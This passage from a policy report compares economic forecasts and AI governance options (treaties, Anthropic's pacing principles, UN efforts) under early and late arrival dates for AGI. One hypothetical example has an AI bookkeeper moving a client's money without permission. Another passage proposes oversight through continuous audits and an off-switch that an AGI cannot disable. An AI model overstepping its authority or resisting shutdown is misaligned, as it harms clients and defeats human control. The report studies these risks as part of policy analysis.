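| Workers' share of output | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 25% | 44.7% | 62% |

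In 2025, 62.6% of adults were working or looking for work. An ageing population would lower this share even without AI, so it falls even when AI progress is slow. With rapid progress it ends up 4.2 points lower than with slow progress, a difference of roughly 10 million people. Unemployment hardly changes, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The Millennium Project's panel may therefore have been wrong to focus on unemployment instead of the share of adults working or looking for work.

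If AI progresses rapidly, AI experts expect the economy to grow by 5.3% a year, more than economists expect, while superforecasters expect 4.0%. AI experts and superforecasters forecast labor force participation of 54.0% and 54.6%, almost the same as economists do. AI experts are more pessimistic for workers, expecting workers' share of output to fall to 40% and unemployment to reach 8%.

The difference between the table's columns is closer to the effect of getting very capable AI early than to the effect of getting AGI at all. If progress is slow until 2030, AGI can still arrive in 2035 or 2045, and the forecasts for 2050 allow for that.

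The economists' estimates of that effect are surprisingly small. Korinek and Suh's model gives growth of 18% a year after AGI, compared with 3.5% in the economists' estimates. The economists' main explanation is that new technology spreads slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mention ageing, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The model leaves out all of these factors.

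Slow adoption is a convincing reason to expect little growth by 2030, but a less convincing one for 2050, when firms would have had 20 years to adopt the technology. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect annual growth to rise only from 3.3% in the late 2020s to 3.5% in the late 2040s. We would expect a larger increase if slow adoption were the main obstacle. The AI experts' forecast, which rises from 3.7% to 5.3%, fits that explanation better.

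The forecasts for office work are also odd. Economists expect white-collar jobs to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, about the same as now, even in the rapid-progress scenario, where AI outperforms every paralegal and clerical worker by 2030. Superforecasters expect 16%. Perhaps people will move into new office jobs, or perhaps economists find it hard to imagine an economy unlike the present one. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the charts of past data in their questionnaire may have kept the forecasts too close to history.

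The economists are also much less certain than their median forecasts suggest. If AI progresses rapidly, their typical range for economic growth in the late 2040s is 1% to 7% a year. Their typical range for labor force participation, which should contain the true figure four times out of five, is 45.5% to 61%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts, they found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would fall below 45%, which would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

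Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' forecasts of labor force participation in 2050. Disagreement about what a given level of AI would do accounted for 39.7% of the variation, while disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.2%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Agreeing on a date for AGI would therefore do little to settle their disagreement about jobs.

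The 0.2% figure probably understates how much speed matters. The calculation combined slow and moderate progress into one case, and rapid progress couldn't contribute much because economists gave it only a 14% chance on average. Economists might also picture different machines when they read "rapid". But these problems would have to be very large to reverse the result.

The participants also assessed a basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult, financed by a 15% value-added tax. Economists were evenly split, with 37.4% in favour and 38.2% against, while the public favoured it by 47.9% to 30.3%. The median economist expected it to have no effect on growth in 2030 and to lower labour force participation by two percentage points, whether or not AI progressed rapidly. Far more economists (71.8%) supported retraining displaced workers. Retraining makes sense if some occupations shrink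 while others grow, but in A Mixed Bag it no longer keeps up once AGI exists.

Karger and colleagues didn't ask whether people would support each policy if AI progressed rapidly. Some participants wrote that rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable, so some of its opponents might change their minds.

A basic income would be easier to afford after rapid AI progress. Payments to today's adult population would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. With rapid progress, the economists' growth rates imply an American economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050, $11 trillion larger than under their ordinary forecast. Less than a third of that difference would cover the payments. Without rapid progress, the government would have to raise the same amount from an economy of $43.7 trillion, though far fewer people might need the income.

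## How does the assumed date change conclusions about governance?

If AGI is only a few years away, governments have to rely on rules that they or the AI companies can introduce within months. If it arrives around 2050, they have time to negotiate treaties and build new international institutions. Work/Technology 2050 puts AGI in the 2030s, but its main international proposals are the kind that take a long time to put in place.

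### Standards, a forecasting agency and a world science body

Two of the study's expert panels rated actions that bear directly on AI, on a scale from 1 to 10. The 2019 draft by The Millennium Project gives these averages:

| Proposed action | Panel | Effectiveness | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| National agency to forecast and assess new technology | Government | 7.12 | 6.51 |
| Standards for ANI and AGI, with a system to enforce them | Government | 6.72 | 5.62 |
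| Standards and governance for the move from ANI to AGI | Science and technology | 7.08 | 5.83 |
| Alternative roadmaps to AGI | Science and technology | 7.13 | 6.30 |
| International S&T Organization | Government | 6.65 | 5.82 |
| International S&T Organization | Science and technology | 6.89 | 6.13 |

The agency would advise lawmakers, courts and ministries on coming technologies and their likely effects. Panellists pointed to Finland, where the parliament's Committee for the Future has members from across the parties and hands out no money, so lobbyists have little reason to approach it. The panel thought such an agency more feasible than the international actions, perhaps because a country can set one up by itself.

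Standards with an enforcement system scored lowest on feasibility. The suggested model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Panellists objected that AI research is much easier to start than a nuclear programme, and that countries could stay out of the system, or join and hide their projects. One thought it might take "a Hiroshima-scale AI disaster" to make countries cooperate. Another expected that by 2050 people would know enough about AI to write standards, "but it will be a bit late by then".

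The feasibility scores are probably too high for AGI. Panellists judged whether an action could come early enough to have a substantial effect by 2050, so standards that took effect in 2042 might still count as feasible. In the scenarios, AGI would have existed for several years by 2042.

The International S&T (science and technology) Organization, or ISTO, appears in two of The Millennium Project's scenarios, with opposite results. In A Mixed Bag, some people want tougher regulation of new technology and others think governments can never keep up with it. In the early 2030s they compromise on ISTO, an online system that gives everyone the latest research, forecasts and risk assessments, and it works fairly well.

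In Turmoil, ISTO has more formal power. Eminent scientists draft definitions and treaties for it, and the UN Security Council can shut down dangerous lines of research. But ISTO's online systems become a battlefield for information and cyber warfare, so people can no longer trust them and the organisation becomes useless.

The date of AGI can't explain the difference, since AGI arrives in the same decade in both stories. Sabotage ruins ISTO, and it is a risk for any shared information system at any time. An early AGI would make the problem harder, though, because a system founded in the early 2030s would have only a few years to earn people's trust.

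### The Millennium Project's study of AGI governance

The organisation then began a study devoted to AGI. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2025) outlines the study's three phases.

In the first, the staff collected the views of 55 AGI leaders from the United States, China, Britain, the European Union, Canada and Russia on 22 questions. A press release from The Millennium Project (2026) describes interviews with all 55. However, slides for a planning meeting (The Millennium Project, 2023) report that the staff interviewed about 25 leaders and "documented" the views of another 30, presumably from talks and articles. Those 30 may never have considered some of the questions.

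The second phase was the Real-Time Delphi of late 2023, with 335 participants by the official count, which evidently includes people who signed in without answering. They assessed 41 possible requirements for governing AGI (Glenn counts 40) and five international models:

1. A UN agency for AGI leads, and existing bodies such as the World Trade Organization handle some of the work.
2. The most powerful AI chips go into a few computing centres under international supervision, and all members of a treaty get equal access.
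3. A body with members from several sectors uses many narrow AI systems to carry out the rules.
4. A UN agency has one division for ANI and another for AGI.
5. AGI emerges from the work of many developers, and nobody owns it.

The fifth is close to the ending of "If Humans Were Free". Glenn's 2025 book on the study includes that scenario but omits the other two, so its readers see only a near-utopian version of the 2050 that AGI makes possible.

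The third phase produced five scenarios of how AGI governance could develop by 2035. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (August 2026) presents them with the results of the first two phases. The 2035 horizon is 15 years earlier than the one in Work/Technology 2050, which fits the general shift in forecasts since 2019.

The work led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, to ask Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI. The panel's members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

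### Should AGI have its own rules?

Glenn argues that the assumed date should change conclusions about governance, because international standards bodies have written their AI rules for narrow systems. An auditor can test a tax program once and certify that version. AGI, as he defines it, keeps rewriting its own code, so a system that passes an audit in January may be a different system by March.

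Glenn wants audits to run continuously, with an automatic off-switch that the AGI can't disable and a log of its changes, like an aircraft's flight recorder. In one of his scenarios, a treaty allows Interpol to freeze an unlicensed AGI. The Delphi participants considered a UN agency that would certify each country's licensing system for non-military AGI. Excluding military AGI leaves a large gap, since Glenn expects governments to race for AGI to gain power.

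The main objection is that lawyers would have to define where ANI ends. One panellist in Work/Technology 2050 asked for definitions that would work as "legally enforceable boundaries". Another predicted that any definition based on current standards would look quaint or even comical by 2050.

Suppose a company's tax software gradually learns to run payroll, draft contracts and plan a client's investments. It isn't obvious at which release it should move from a UN agency's ANI division to its AGI division. The company would argue for whichever division had the looser rules, and each division could treat borderline cases as the other's job. People already disagree about whether today's models are narrow, so this problem would arise well before 2050.

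A law can avoid the word "AGI" by using thresholds that a court can check without deciding what general intelligence is. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

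Computing thresholds, however, go out of date quickly. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate in recent figures used to update Cotra's model, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could be matched with only 10²⁴ in about two years. Anthropic suggests reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually basing them on what models can do. Regulators would then face some of the difficulty of defining abilities again, though a specific ability, such as breaking into computer networks, is easier to test for than generality.

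### How long would a treaty take?

Glenn estimates that an AGI treaty and a system to enforce it could take "ten, twenty, or more years". Past arms-control treaties have also taken years. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970, nearly five years after the United States presented a draft in August 1965. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, about 17 years after negotiators in Geneva set up a working group in 1980.

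Even technical standards are slow to develop. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the international standard for managing AI risks took four to five years. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thought that was far too long.

Subtracting these lead times from three possible dates for AGI gives the latest year in which talks could start (author's own calculation):

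| AGI arrives in | 5 years, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 10 years, Glenn's lower figure | 17 years, like the Chemical Weapons Convention | 20 years, Glenn's higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2030 | 2025 | 2018 | 2015 |
| 2042 | 2037 | 2032 | 2025 | 2022 |
| 2050 | 2045 | 2040 | 2033 | 2030 |

If AGI arrives in 2035, only a treaty negotiated as quickly as the Non-Proliferation Treaty could still be ready in time. If it arrives in 2050, all four treaty timelines are possible, but negotiations on the slowest one would have to start by 2030. By Glenn's fastest estimate, talks that began when the Millennium Project released its report in August 2026 would end in 2036, a year after the report's scenarios end.

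Five years is also optimistic for an AGI treaty, which would need new inspectors and an agreed definition of AGI. When the nuclear talks began, only five countries had tested a bomb, and the IAEA already existed to carry out inspections. Negotiators on chemical weapons knew what they were banning. A frightening accident might, however, lead governments to negotiate faster.

The deadline also depends on the treaty's purpose. If AGI arrives in 2035 and comes into general use in 2050, a treaty that takes effect in 2044 is nine years too late to control how companies build the first systems, but it is still six years ahead of general use and can set rules for most uses in time. Glenn cares most about the conditions under which AGI first develops, so his treaty has the earlier deadline.

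Nobody knows the date, so governments have to think in probabilities. A treaty that takes ten years to complete, starting in 2027, would be ready in 2037. It would have a better than 80% chance of being in time on the figures of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, and about a 43% chance on Scott Alexander's dates, assuming a straight line between his estimates for 2034 and 2045. If the treaty took 20 years, those chances would fall to just over 60% and less than 25%, respectively. The ten-year treaty is therefore worth starting even on Alexander's dates, but governments would need something faster in the meantime.

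### Measures for AGI within a few years

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that what he calls powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a data center", could exist within one to two years. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for the companies that build the most advanced AI. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles:

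1. Companies assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model, when they start to use it internally and when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or an approved outside body tests and audits the models, and the authorities can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to that of employees.
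4. A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much stronger model to improve the next one. The regulator can extend the wait.
5. Models that reach a certain level of ability have to meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities can stop their training or use.

None of this requires a treaty. The fourth principle depends most on the date, because its purpose is to keep people involved when AI starts to improve AI. If five generations of models separate today's AI from AGI, waiting 60 to 90 days each time would add 10 to 15 months. That is far less than the decade a treaty may need, but it is close to what Amodei hoped for in September, when he argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

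A 90-day wait is more valuable the more AI speeds up research. In AI 2027, AI makes research about 50 times faster by September 2027, so 90 days would bring more than 12 years' worth of ordinary progress. If AI hardly speeds up research, the same wait mainly delays better products.

Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, and it has delayed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment (how closely the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions).

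Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that it would constrain companies enough. The main companies already test their models, and he can't see how to specify a risk report so that a determined company couldn't game it. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California law and keeps another for its own use. He also finds that evaluators haven't received the full access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

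Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build superintelligent AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits.

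Domestic laws can be slow too. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes US AI legislation as largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but the White House could resist it. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) therefore urged AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, one that outsiders could verify. But companies can't replace governments entirely. Amodei warned the same month that some useful forms of coordination between companies raise legal problems and need government support.

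Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that, as of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In the statement, which Zvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean influencing when developers in a given country, or worldwide, reach a specified level of AI.

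The employees were asking for the ability to slow down, which is easier to justify than a slowdown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that people who disagree about halting AI development should still want humanity to be able to halt it. This argument holds whether the assumed date is early or late, because building the tools for a halt requires giving up far less than using them. The tools also carry a risk, since whoever controls them gains power over the whole industry.

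### Measures for AGI decades away

A later date gives the UN a realistic role. Its recent record shows how fast it moves:

- **September 2024:** UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact, the first universal agreement on AI governance.
- **September 2025:** the UN launches a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and invites candidates for a 40-member scientific panel, as described in United Nations' *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*.
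- **July 2026:** the Dialogue meets in Geneva, where Secretary-General António Guterres calls for a global system to govern AI, according to Africanews' *UN Secretary-General calls for AI regulation* (2026).
- **November 2026:** at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asks governments to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight.

In September 2025 Guterres praised the speed of the first step, which was quick for an organisation of 193 countries. But more than two years after the compact, he was still asking for a common foundation for AI safety. At the close of the Barbados summit, he called on countries to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He leaves office at the end of December. According to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, governments have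 yet to select his successor, and international regulation is unlikely while the United States and China compete for the lead.

A statement of principles by the end of 2027 seems possible. A binding treaty would take longer. If talks start in 2027, the treaty would come into force in 2032 at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or in 2044 at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Two governments can act faster than 193. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, though it can't control what companies build.

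Extra time also creates a risk that negotiators will write rules for the wrong technology. Inspectors guided by the scenarios from 2016, for example, would have visited neuroscience laboratories while the important work went on elsewhere. A treaty for 2050 should therefore specify who may inspect and how countries share information, and leave technical limits to a body that can change them.

### Measures for slow adoption

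If AGI arrives in 2030 but organisations take until 2050 to adopt it widely, existing regulators have time to write most of the rules on its use. An accounting regulator could decide who signs an audit that AI has prepared, and insurers could learn from early claims who tends to be at fault. Governments could provide income support, including a basic income, in response to actual losses of earnings.

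Slow adoption gives much less protection against misuse. A hospital may need ten years to replace its records system, but a criminal with one capable AI can attack that system straight away. Defences have to be ready when dangerous AI arrives, even if widespread use is decades away.

Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* recommends resilience in cybersecurity, the economy, information and institutions. It gives the example of open models, which spread power more widely but which anyone can misuse, so society needs stronger defences. Anthropic's June framework was written for much shorter timelines, but it also includes spending to help society withstand cyber and biological attacks.

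### Which measures make sense on every date?

The table compares the main proposals:

| Measure | AGI by about 2030 | AGI around 2050 | Cost if the date is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Useful | Useful | Paperwork |
| Outside testing | Useful | Useful | Some delay and expense |
| Defences against cyber and biological attacks | Useful | Useful | Small, since such attacks happen without AGI |
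| National forecasting agency | Useful if set up soon | Useful | Small |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Useful | Of little use until AI speeds up research | Later access to better models |
| AGI treaty | Probably too late | Useful | Rules for the wrong technology |
| Halt to frontier development | Buys time | Gives up years of progress | Very large |

Incident reporting works for both narrow AI and AGI. If an AI bookkeeper moves a client's money without permission, a report lets other firms look for the same fault. Anthropic's framework gives developers 15 days to report serious security incidents. Guterres wanted countries to share lessons from serious incidents and build their own capacity to test AI, according to a report from the Barbados summit, WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

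Outside testing also shows governments how quickly AI is improving, so they can bring expensive measures forward if progress is faster than they expected. This works only if the tests are hard to game, so Zvi's doubts matter here too.

A halt is the most harmful measure to get wrong, but the harm depends heavily on what it covers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose to stop dangerous advances while people keep access to current, safe applications. If superintelligence is 30 years away, a ban on superintelligence alone would block almost nothing for most of that time, while a ban on all models stronger than today's would also block those that might have improved medicine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* allows that a halt might have to last for decades before research makes it safe to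 resume development.

The second model in the AGI study, which puts the most powerful chips into a few supervised centres, is also risky if AGI comes late. Those centres might help control a dangerous system in 2030. But if AGI didn't arrive until 2060, whoever ran them would have controlled much of the world's computing for a generation before the danger that justified this appeared.

Some measures could take effect only when AI reaches a specified capability. For example, Congress could pass Amodei's waiting period now and have it take effect once outside tests show that AI speeds up AI research by a set amount. The rule would be ready if that happened in 2027, and if it took until 2045, the rule would not have delayed companies in the meantime.
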